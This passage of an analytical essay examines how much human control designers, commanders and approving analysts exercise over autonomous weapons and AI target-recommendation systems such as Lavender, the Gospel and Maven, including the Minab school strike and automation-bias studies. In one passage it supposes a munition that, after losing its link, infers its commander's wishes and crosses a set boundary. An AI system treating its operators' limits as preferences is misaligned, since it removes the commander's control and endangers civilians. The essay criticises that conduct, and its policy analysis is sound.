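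The review works best when the weapon examined is the same one used in war, and when the reviewers can explain what it does. A trained classifier is hard to explain. Reviewers can see how often it was wrong in tests, but not always why, so they can't easily predict which untested scenes will cause errors. In the ICRC's view, using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind.

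A weapon that keeps learning after activation is a more serious problem, because it is no longer the version that was tested. The ICRC thinks such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and wants a treaty to prohibit weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, agrees that learning systems are hard to predict but suggests that human control may be unnecessary, or even detrimental, to obeying the law. That could be true if the machine made fewer mistakes than people do, but somebody would have to show that it does, which is hardest for a weapon that changes in use.

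Designers can avoid much of this by freezing the classifier before deployment and treating each update as a new version. States then have to decide which updates need a new review. Trabucco mentions reviews of "substantially altered" systems, which leaves open what counts as substantial. Lowering the munition's threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 changes a single number, but in the invented test above it raises the number of civilian vehicles treated as targets from 2 to 15. A sensible rule would depend on how much the weapon's behaviour changes, rather than how much code is new. Boardman and McNeish also recommend reassessing systems when they are connected, since the combination can behave in ways that neither system did alone.

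### Do programmers control the attack?

Trabucco treats human control as a series of judgments that people embed in a weapon at each stage of its life cycle. Developers embed theirs when they select a machine-learning technique, compile and clean the training data, and design the interface. Her 2025 article on design and development is the first of three, and the other two cover commanders and operators. In her summary for Just Security, she writes, "Human control, therefore, starts with the code", and adds that operators have in some ways the least control of anyone involved.

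Trabucco does not claim that developers alone control the attack. In her earlier essay, she asked whether designing a system's architecture gives a developer meaningful control, and left the question open. She also declined to say that the judgments made at all the stages together amount to meaningful control. Her account is most useful as a list of points at which someone could make a better decision.

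The Hoover Institution essay goes further, arguing that human control is greatest during political decisions and early research, and smallest when the weapon is in use. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) equates the two in its title. It suggests that people who want a minimum of human involvement for ethical reasons could make that a requirement separate from control.

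If control means the power to change how a weapon behaves, its makers have more of it than anyone else. A mistake in the target profile can recur in every mission, whereas a careless commander endangers one area at a time.

That is only one part of control. Boardman and McNeish list six dimensions from earlier NATO research: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system and the ability to predict what it will do. The munition's designers do well on most of them, but not on understanding the situation, because they don't know who will be on the road. They can predict how the munition will respond to a type of scene, but not whom it will kill.

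Sari (2026) and the ICRC disagree about when the legal duty to verify targets can be met, but on both views a programmer can prepare the verification and cannot carry it out. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari argues that the duty concerns the particular person or object selected for attack, so nobody can complete it when they activate the weapon, let alone when they design it. The ICRC places the whole legal assessment before activation, but it requires users to assess every possible strike throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, and a programmer does not know either.

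### Orders written in advance

One way to combine designers' knowledge of the weapon with commanders' knowledge of the mission is to require them to work through the attack together beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when people can't intervene. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

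Devitt proposes the directive for systems that act too fast for people to follow, systems that act so slowly that people stop paying attention, and groups too large to follow. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others. They would run the weapon through simulated missions, slowing down a fast system and speeding up a slow one so that people could judge each step at their own pace. The commander in charge would then sign a document that describes the weapon and the conditions it can cope with. The document would also set out the authorised missions and limits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, and the safety and record-keeping procedures. It would separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. Devitt doesn't specify legal limits for any particular weapon, and wants a directive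 only where using the weapon is justified.

This would be a real improvement for the munition, because someone would have to decide how it should respond to ambulances and bulldozers, and write the answer down before launch. But the medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because patients sign for themselves, whereas the people under the munition have agreed to nothing. A doctor following a care directive can also notice that the patient's condition isn't the one it describes, while the munition can only compare its sensor readings with situations the planners thought of.

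A directive can't repair the design either. A commander who learns of a weakness can keep the munition on the ground, shorten its flight or send it to an empty area, but can't retrain the classifier, add a radio link or display a score that the software doesn't pass to the screen. Trabucco thinks commanders need to know when a system is likely to fail, but not how to code. If the training images included no school buses, the designers need to tell the commander of a morning mission along a main road, because tests on a range without buses would not have revealed the problem.

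## What does a commander decide by deploying an autonomous weapon?

A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon decides that it may attack anything matching its target profile, within a certain area and until a certain time. This decision is made further ahead of the attack than a soldier's decision to fire a rifle at somebody, and is less specific, because it concerns a kind of target rather than a particular person.

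In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, explains that the user of a semi-autonomous weapon chooses a target, or a specific group of targets, and then activates the weapon. The user of an autonomous weapon, he explains, activates it first, and the weapon then selects its target.

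Boulanin and colleagues think an attack begins when the weapon is activated. From then on, any person or object in the area that fits the profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors haven't detected it yet. They compare this with mines, citing a 1982 survey in which members of a society of military lawyers generally felt that an attack takes place whenever a laid mine directly endangers somebody. A rival view is that the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If Boulanin and colleagues are right, the commander has to judge whether the whole search is lawful before it starts, and the duty to call off an unlawful attack applies for as long as the weapon is in the air.

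### NATO's six steps with and without a known target

NATO's targeting process has the same six steps for every weapon, but commanders and their staff decide less during those steps when the weapon has to find its own target. For example, to open a route for aircraft through enemy air defences, the staff could aim a missile at one known radar or send a Harpy to search for radars.

| Step | Missile aimed at a known radar | Harpy sent to search |
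|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Open the route by Tuesday | The same |
| 2. Possible targets | Staff locate the radar and study what stands around it | Staff list types of radar and areas where they may be |
| 3. Capabilities | Staff estimate the damage at that site | Staff estimate the damage at a typical site |
| 4. Decision | The commander approves an attack on that radar | The commander approves attacks on any radar of those types |
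| 5. Planning and execution | A crew sets the coordinates, checks the site again and fires | A crew sets the area and search time and launches the drone |
| 6. Assessment | Staff check whether the strike destroyed the radar | Staff first have to find out which radar the drone hit, if any |

The two missions differ at the second step. Nobody considers the surroundings of the radar the Harpy will hit, unless the staff happen to have studied that site. A good staff could study every known site in the area, but not the surroundings of a radar that arrives later.

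Armed forces distinguish deliberate targeting from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, they attack objectives that they know exist and can map with reasonable certainty, such as a bridge. In dynamic targeting, they pursue targets of opportunity, such as a rocket launcher that drives out of a barn, fires and leaves. When people attack the launcher themselves, they still go through much of the targeting process in a few minutes. Someone looks at that particular launcher, considers what is near it, picks a weapon and decides whether to attack.

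A Harpy mission has features of both. The launch can follow days of careful planning, but the weapon may strike a radar that nobody had located, and no person repeats the steps for that radar.

### Target type, area, time and rules of engagement

Commanders can narrow what an autonomous weapon may hit. Work reports that the US military has deliberately restricted the target types, search areas and search times of its own autonomous weapons.

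The commander can often choose which types of target the weapon may attack by selecting entries from its library of target profiles. Boulanin and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that everything matching a profile is a lawful target if the profile covers only things that are military by nature and their status won't change during the mission. The assumption can fail for a bridge, which may stop being a military objective partway through the mission if the enemy stops using it.

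The CBU-105, an American bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles that a person has picked. Each munition then selects a vehicle by itself. One bomb covers at most 1,500 by 500 feet. The LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon, could search about 2,300 times that area, or 62 square miles, for missile launchers. Software chooses the individual vehicles in both cases, but the CBU-105's user has already chosen a particular group of vehicles, while the LOCAAS's user has chosen only an area to search.

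The LOCAAS passed its tests but never entered service. According to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search became longer or wider. A data link could have solved this, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to interfere with. Work reasonably cites the case as evidence of American caution. It also shows that, even with good test results, officials did not trust limits on area and time to make up for the lack of a data link.

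**Time.** The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. For a ship that can travel at speed *v* in any direction, that area after time *t* is a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 30 knots, the circle covers about 177 square nautical miles after fifteen minutes and about 707 after thirty. Doubling the time quadruples the area and roughly quadruples the number of other ships that might be inside. When the target can move, commanders can therefore greatly reduce that number by keeping the flight short.

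**Rules of engagement** are orders that set out when, where and against whom forces may use force, and they can forbid a mode of operation. The British Brimstone missile can search for vehicles inside a "kill box", an area that an operator designates. An early version had only this autonomous mode. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) reports that this version was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. To comply, the Royal Air Force had the missiles modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

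### What the commander of a Harpy knows

The commander of a Harpy knows the type of target, the area, the flight time and the power of the warhead. The staff may also have a map of known radars, hospitals and schools, and should know whether any friendly radars are in the area.

The commander doesn't know whether the drone will find a radar, because it can only home on one that is transmitting. The commander also doesn't know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be standing next to it. The newer version, the Harpy NG, can search for up to nine hours. If the staff's latest photographs were taken at nine in the morning and the drone starts searching at noon, it may strike at nine in the evening, when the photographs are twelve hours old.

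Twelve hours is long enough for an enemy to move a mobile radar. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that it can be moved from an uninhabited place to somewhere near a school or hospital. The radar's signal may be exactly the same there, so the drone would respond to it in the same way. The commander sets a boundary for the drone, but the enemy has a good deal of influence over what is inside it.

A commander can respond by limiting the search to open country, shortening it from nine hours to forty minutes, or having another aircraft watch the area until launch. Each of these makes the commander's picture of the area more likely to be accurate at the moment of the strike, but also makes the Harpy more likely to run out of time before it finds a target. The long search is much of the reason for buying such a weapon, so a commander who always limits it to a few minutes might as well use another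 weapon.

### Twenty tanks and two thousand civilian vehicles

A simple calculation with invented figures helps separate the commander's influence from the designer's. Suppose a weapon recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. It inspects each vehicle once, and the commander has sent enough munitions to attack every vehicle the software classifies as a tank.

The expected number of tanks attacked is the number of tanks times 0.95, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is the number of civilian vehicles times 0.01. The third row of the table uses a stricter confidence threshold, at which the weapon recognises only 70% of tanks but mistakes only 0.1% of civilian vehicles for tanks.

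| Area and setting | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tanks, 2,000 civilian vehicles | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 20 tanks, 50 civilian vehicles | 19 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 20 tanks, 2,000 civilian vehicles, stricter threshold | 14 | 2 | 13% |

In the first area, the weapon classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly but still hits more of them than tanks, because civilian vehicles outnumber tanks a hundred to one. A commander who heard only "99% accurate" might make the serious mistake of approving this mission.

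The commander determines how many vehicles the weapon encounters by choosing the place and hour, while its error rates depend on the designers. Moving the mission to the second area cuts wrongful attacks by a factor of forty without letting any more tanks escape. The stricter threshold cuts them by a factor of ten but lets five more tanks escape. If the designers made the threshold adjustable, the commander can choose between the first and third rows, but can't combine the 95% detection rate with the 0.1% false-alarm rate.

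This overstates the commander's power, because the second area is useful only if the tanks are there. An enemy who knows about the weapon has a strong reason to park them among the 2,000 civilian vehicles.

The commander also has to estimate the number of civilian vehicles. If the staff expect 50 and a market brings 400, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 4, not 0.5. Even if the estimate of 50 is right, 0.5 is only an average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

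A longer search raises the expected number of wrongful attacks in two ways. First, more vehicles arrive. If 100 more civilian vehicles drive through the second area every hour, an hour's search exposes 150 of them and the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.5 to 1.5. In a ten-minute search it would be about 0.7. Second, a weapon that circles may inspect the same vehicle repeatedly. With ten independent inspections, the chance of mistaking a given civilian vehicle for a tank at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, so the expected number of wrongful attacks among the original 50 vehicles is 4.8. That figure is probably too high, since software that classifies a bus correctly once will usually do so again. But the designers should tell the commander whether they measured the error rate per vehicle or per inspection.

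### The case for control by planning

Several authors think careful planning can give people enough control over an autonomous weapon, or at least that it gets too little attention in debates about control. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that any analysis of human control should center on military targeting practice. In *Autonomous weapons: operationalizing meaningful human control*, a post for the ICRC's blog also from 2018, she adds that abstract concepts are of little use if they do not account for the conditions in which armed forces have to apply them. She suggests that meaningful human control may not be the only or the best way to describe the human role.

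Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that states may lawfully use weapons that carry out targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations. The state must follow steps similar to NATO's, and humans must still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon, given the conditions at the time. This last requirement is awkward because the commander knows the conditions at launch, which may differ from those at the strike.

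There is also evidence that a person at the trigger is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The American research organisation CNA (2018) concluded from its analyses of recent military operations that controlling only the final decision to fire would not protect civilians adequately. It recommends a combination of good practice in targeting, policy and testing. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those misidentifications. This is a strong argument for better planning, but not for relying on planning without a person making the final decision to fire, because the record doesn't show how many wrong strikes the people at the trigger prevented.

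Work thinks a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack is enough, if the weapon's later actions are directly tied to that decision. He objects to requiring human supervision at every step and cites the CBU-105. Its 40 munitions strike within seconds of their release, so supervising them would take 40 people, one for each munition. He also worries that such a rule would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might do more harm to civilians.

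His argument is convincing for the CBU-105, whose user picked the group of vehicles, but less so for a Harpy. Another of his principles requires anyone who authorises an attack to have enough information about the intended target, the environment and the presence of noncombatants. A commander can have that information about a column of tanks to be attacked in the next few seconds, but hardly about an unknown radar that a Harpy might attack at some point in the next nine hours.

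### Meaningful human command

Some authors would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Devitt, who proposed advance directives for autonomous weapons, used the term first. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in an article also called *Meaningful Human Command*, base it instead on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, general method and desired end state (the commander's intent), and subordinates use their initiative within those bounds. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to treat autonomous machines similarly, partly because of jamming and delay, which Schmitt and Thurnher also expected to push people out of the loop.

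Hepworth and colleagues illustrate mission command with a fictional unarmed vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues count this as mission command working well.

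Acting on what the software infers its commander wants may be acceptable in an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon. A munition ordered to stay west of a river might infer that the commander mainly wants the tanks destroyed, and follow them east when its link fails. The software would then be treating the commander's limits as preferences to weigh against the objective, and nobody could rely on them when judging whether the attack was lawful. Mission command works between people because a subordinate officer understands the law, can recognise a bad order and can answer for a bad decision. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust between a commander and a subordinate doesn't carry over to machines. If commanders direct weapons by intent, at least the limits on target type, area and time should be fixed, however much freedom the software has within them.

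### Targets of opportunity and civilians who arrive later

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that control at the planning stage can have some value in deliberate targeting, when the objectives are known and mapped. They consider it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, because the planners don't have the particular target in front of them. They also object that planning-stage control leaves the weapon's autonomy unrestrained after deployment. A state owes civilians a duty of care throughout an attack, but if its last chance to act was at launch, it has no reliable way to fulfil that duty when a bus drives into the area an hour later. They consider this especially serious for loitering weapons such as the Harpy NG. In an earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they note that the ICRC also finds "human control in the wider loop" inadequate under humanitarian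 law.

They make the point more precise with a definition by Johannes Himmelreich. On his account, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order such that:

1. if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The outcome "the Harpy hits this particular radar" meets the second condition, because there is no strike without a launch, but fails the first, because in many similar situations the drone would find a different radar first, or none. Whether "the Harpy hits an enemy radar and no civilians" meets the first condition depends on what counts as relevantly similar. If the radar stands on an empty ridge and can't move within the search time, the outcome may be the same across all the situations worth considering. If the radar is on a lorry near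 a town, it won't be. So a commander can control the outcome in one place and not in another, with the same weapon and the same order. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that this kind of control needs high confidence that the battlefield matches the commander's picture of it, and that confidence declines as the battlefield becomes more crowded and confused.

Susanne Burri thinks the worry disappears if conscientious commanders deploy these weapons only where the weapons can identify sufficient conditions for permissible killing. That is a good rule, but Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the commander still has to know whether the present case is one of those, which becomes hard in a changing environment.

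### Can tighter limits answer the objection?

Wood (2026) gives the fullest recent defence of planning, arguing that control doesn't have to be simultaneous with the attack. In his example, an anti-tank weapon can't tell tanks from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. Soldiers use the same kind of judgment with grenades, which can't distinguish one person from another. Wood thinks precautions should increase with the time and distance between release and impact. He assumes that commanders act in good faith and excludes weapons that learn during use.

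Wood's reply works well for dangers that the commander can foresee, like the bulldozers, but less well for the bus that arrives after launch. He compares an autonomous weapon to a smart thermostat that he can adjust only in the morning. He knows that a colleague with a medical condition will visit later, but the room is too cold for the colleague. Wood says that he controlled the thermostat all along and merely failed to think of his colleague. If the colleague had turned up unannounced, however, Wood would have needed to adjust the thermostat later in the day, no matter how carefully he had set it that morning.

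Wood also says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence. If we use the word "control" that way, the Harpy's commander is always in control, and the question becomes whether launching the weapon for nine hours near a town was negligent. Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection still stands, because they are asking whether the state can still protect people after the launch.

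The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject "boxed autonomy", in which a commander sets limits and the weapon chooses targets within them, but they make an exception if the area and time are so narrow that people can reliably trace the choice of target back to a human. Their example is several missiles fired at a specific line of tanks, where the missiles only divide the tanks among themselves. Wood writes in a footnote that responsible use will demand narrow limits of area and time. Both sides would probably accept a two-minute search of a desert valley that the staff have just watched. They would probably disagree about Brimstone's kill box. The missile can't loiter, so its operator must be convinced that valid targets are there at that moment. Amoroso and Tamburrini still think the missile makes the targeting decision, and call it a borderline case.

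Boulanin and colleagues give the most useful test, which is whether the commander's planning assumptions will stay true until the weapon strikes or stops searching. They think limits on area and time may help a commander rely on those assumptions where there are no civilians and little can change. If targets are among civilians and circumstances change quickly, they want real-time supervision as well as those limits, and they expect supervision to be necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. A deep-water mine that attacks only submarines can pass this test for a long time, because civilians are unlikely to come near it. A Harpy over a region with mobile radars and towns may fail within ten minutes, if that is long enough to drive a radar next to a school.

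## How much does human approval count when a machine proposes the target?

If someone moves a radar next to a school while a Harpy circles overhead, nobody checks the site again before the strike. One remedy is to have software propose targets and a person approve or refuse each attack. Because of this approval step, the weapon isn't autonomous. Armed forces call the software a decision-support system. Israel has used such systems in Gaza, and the United States relied heavily on one in its war against Iran in 2026.

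Officials often cite human approval of machine-proposed targets when they promise that humans still make the decisions. The value of that approval depends on what the person can find out, how long they have to decide, and what happens if they refuse.

### What approval requires

Software might propose a building as a weapons store and show an analyst an address, a photograph, a score of 0.93 and buttons to approve or reject it. If the score comes from an old database entry and the analyst checks it against the same database, the check will confirm the proposal even if the entry is wrong. The analyst needs **independent information**, meaning evidence that doesn't share the software's source of error.

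Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and 10 are wrong. An analyst with separate sources might spot 8 of the 10, which leaves 2 wrongful attacks. An analyst with only the software's material might spot none, which leaves 10. In both cases, the official record would show that a person approved every attack.

**Time** is easier to calculate. Reviewing 100 proposals at twenty minutes each takes about 33 hours, or one shift for four analysts. A thousand proposals a day would take about 42 analysts. A commander who has only four must slow the attacks or accept reviews of about two minutes. In a book quoted by Progressive Hub, which republished an investigation discussed below, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding targets and approving them.

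**Freedom to refuse** a target may be missing in practice even if the rules grant it, for instance if superiors expect a daily number of targets or if only refusals need a written justification. The refusal rate is a rough check. If 10% of proposals are wrong and analysts refuse 1% of all proposals, they miss at least nine in ten errors. A refusal rate of 10% wouldn't show that they catch the errors, since they may be refusing correct proposals.

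A reviewer who can only approve or reject the software's targets can't add a wrongful attack to the list. Even careless approval is therefore no worse for civilians than letting the software attack everything on the same list. But officials who believe that somebody checks every target may accept less accurate software or request more targets, and a weak check can then do more harm than good.

### Lavender and the Gospel

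The best-known allegations about careless approval concern two Israeli systems. The magazines +972 and Local Call reported on the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) in 2023 and on Lavender in April 2024. According to Common Dreams, the Gospel proposes buildings as targets, while Lavender marks people. The report on Lavender drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Lavender identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024).

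According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping permission early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had marked somebody or to examine the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the person was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases, and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

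If that rate held for all 37,000 people, the list contained about 3,700 errors. This isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army didn't necessarily attack everyone on the list.

The claims about the Gospel are less specific. The Conversation repeats +972's report that the system generates targets "almost automatically" and that a former intelligence officer called it a "mass assassination factory".

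In its fullest response to this account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) denies that either tool selects targets autonomously or that the army uses them to break international law. Its rules require an analyst to examine the basis of a suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. Neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one.

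The two sides disagree less about the Gospel than their language suggests. The army says the tool suggests objects for analysts to research that are more likely to have a military link, which effectively means it nominates targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes an earlier army statement acknowledging "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

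The army and the officers disagree more seriously about Lavender, but the army mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they say people did. Both accounts could be partly true if staff ignored the rules in the first weeks of the war. The army's answer gives no figures for review times, refusals or errors. Its critics rely on anonymous sources, and the 20-second figure comes from only one of them.

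There is also some reason to doubt that figure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

This would shift responsibility upwards without making the approvals any better. If commanders accepted a list with many errors and told analysts to rely on it, the analysts were following a policy rather than showing a psychological bias. Training them to be more sceptical would do little unless the policy changed too. Records of how long analysts had each file open, what else they consulted and how often they refused approval would settle much of the dispute.

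### Maven and the school in Minab

The American system, Project Maven, began more modestly in 2017 as a Pentagon project to help analysts search drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Its current software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence, and presents commanders with options for a strike. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

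O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and had prepared targets before the war, so this figure doesn't measure how long each review took. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do, but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

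Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. He may well be right, but human authority did not prevent the Minab school strike.

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes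 as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting intelligence database.

That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and the software listed it as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such lists, and Maven cut much of the work to several minutes. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated information, though the officials couldn't say why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

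Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had weakened another safeguard by cutting several of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such a review wasn't mandatory, and according to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure went beyond negligence.

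The Pentagon's own findings may correct some of this. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Pentagon's report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

A Tomahawk has a human in the loop, but if the officials' account is right, whoever approved this target didn't know what it was, and more approvals of the same kind would have added little. Analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally all take part in the process, but they can't correct a wrong record if they all rely on it.

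It is harder to say how much the software contributed. The outdated record could have led to the same strike without Maven. The software probably made matters worse because it let staff process so many targets so quickly, and because some staff thought it was doing the checks for them.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows a different limitation. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that American forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the troops had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said the three were farm workers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim.

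The software correctly detected a vehicle but couldn't establish who was inside. Shabibi found more civilian harm in the years after Maven reached Somalia, and no evidence that the software had reduced it. That doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, and the number of strikes it assisted in that period remains secret.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The staff who expected Maven to flag old data may have made an error of omission. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

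Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

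People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest and the measure is indirect. It counts people who switch from a right answer to a wrong one together with people who switch from a wrong answer to a right one, even though the second group is using the advice as intended.

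Kahn and colleagues separated the two in a more relevant sample. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
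|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

After adjusting for differences in practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. The predicted rates have 95% confidence intervals of 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The study can't show that the cadets' training was the reason for the difference. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

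The public's practice score of 52% was hardly better than chance, since there were only two answers to choose from. People who know they are guessing have good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system, so part of this "bias" may be sensible.

The last row of the table seems to show much more distrust than bias, and Kahn and colleagues read it that way, though they caution that people may simply have been confident in their first answer. They say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. When advice is right or wrong at random and there are only two answers, it should contradict people about half the time. That would be roughly 260 of the cadets' easier trials with AI advice, but the study's table lists 516, which is about all of them. The 44% therefore probably includes many cadets who already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. Until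 this discrepancy is explained, the figure is poor evidence of widespread distrust.

The cadets changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the source as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the source was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

These results count against the idea that people approve whatever a machine proposes. But participants in these experiments judged the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst who receives a proposed target sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate opinion. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and an army is unlikely to field a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying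 accuracy. An analyst whose last 200 approvals were all correct may look less closely at the next one. The rate in a targeting cell could be much higher than 8%, and these experiments did not measure it.

### The USS Vincennes

People can also make mistakes when the machine's data is correct. The official investigation found that the USS Vincennes's Aegis combat system held correct data about Iran Air Flight 655 when the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

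Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion. They say Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Puscas instead blames the confusing display and too much trust in the system. If the crew distrusted a correct answer, they needed more confidence in the machine. But if the display misled them, they may have believed they were following it, and more confidence would have made things worse.

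The case shows that a human decision isn't always the safer one, because frightened people can misinterpret good information and attack. Adding a person to the process adds their errors as well as their judgment. But the case is a weak argument for telling operators to trust their systems more, since correct data inside a computer doesn't help a crew that misreads the screen.

One disaster can't show how often this happens, or whether Aegis would have done better across many encounters. People are also less likely to investigate cases in which a crew checked again and held fire.

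The crew of the Vincennes also had more power than an analyst who approves proposals, because they could attack an aircraft that the system hadn't classified as hostile. If Kahn and colleagues are right about what Aegis reported, a rule requiring both the crew and the system to identify a target as hostile would have prevented the attack. If a crew and a system each mistake 5% of airliners for enemies, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the crew relies entirely on the system's display for information about the aircraft. The rule would also let more real attackers through, which a captain who expects to be hit within minutes may find unacceptable.

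### Independent evidence, delay and training

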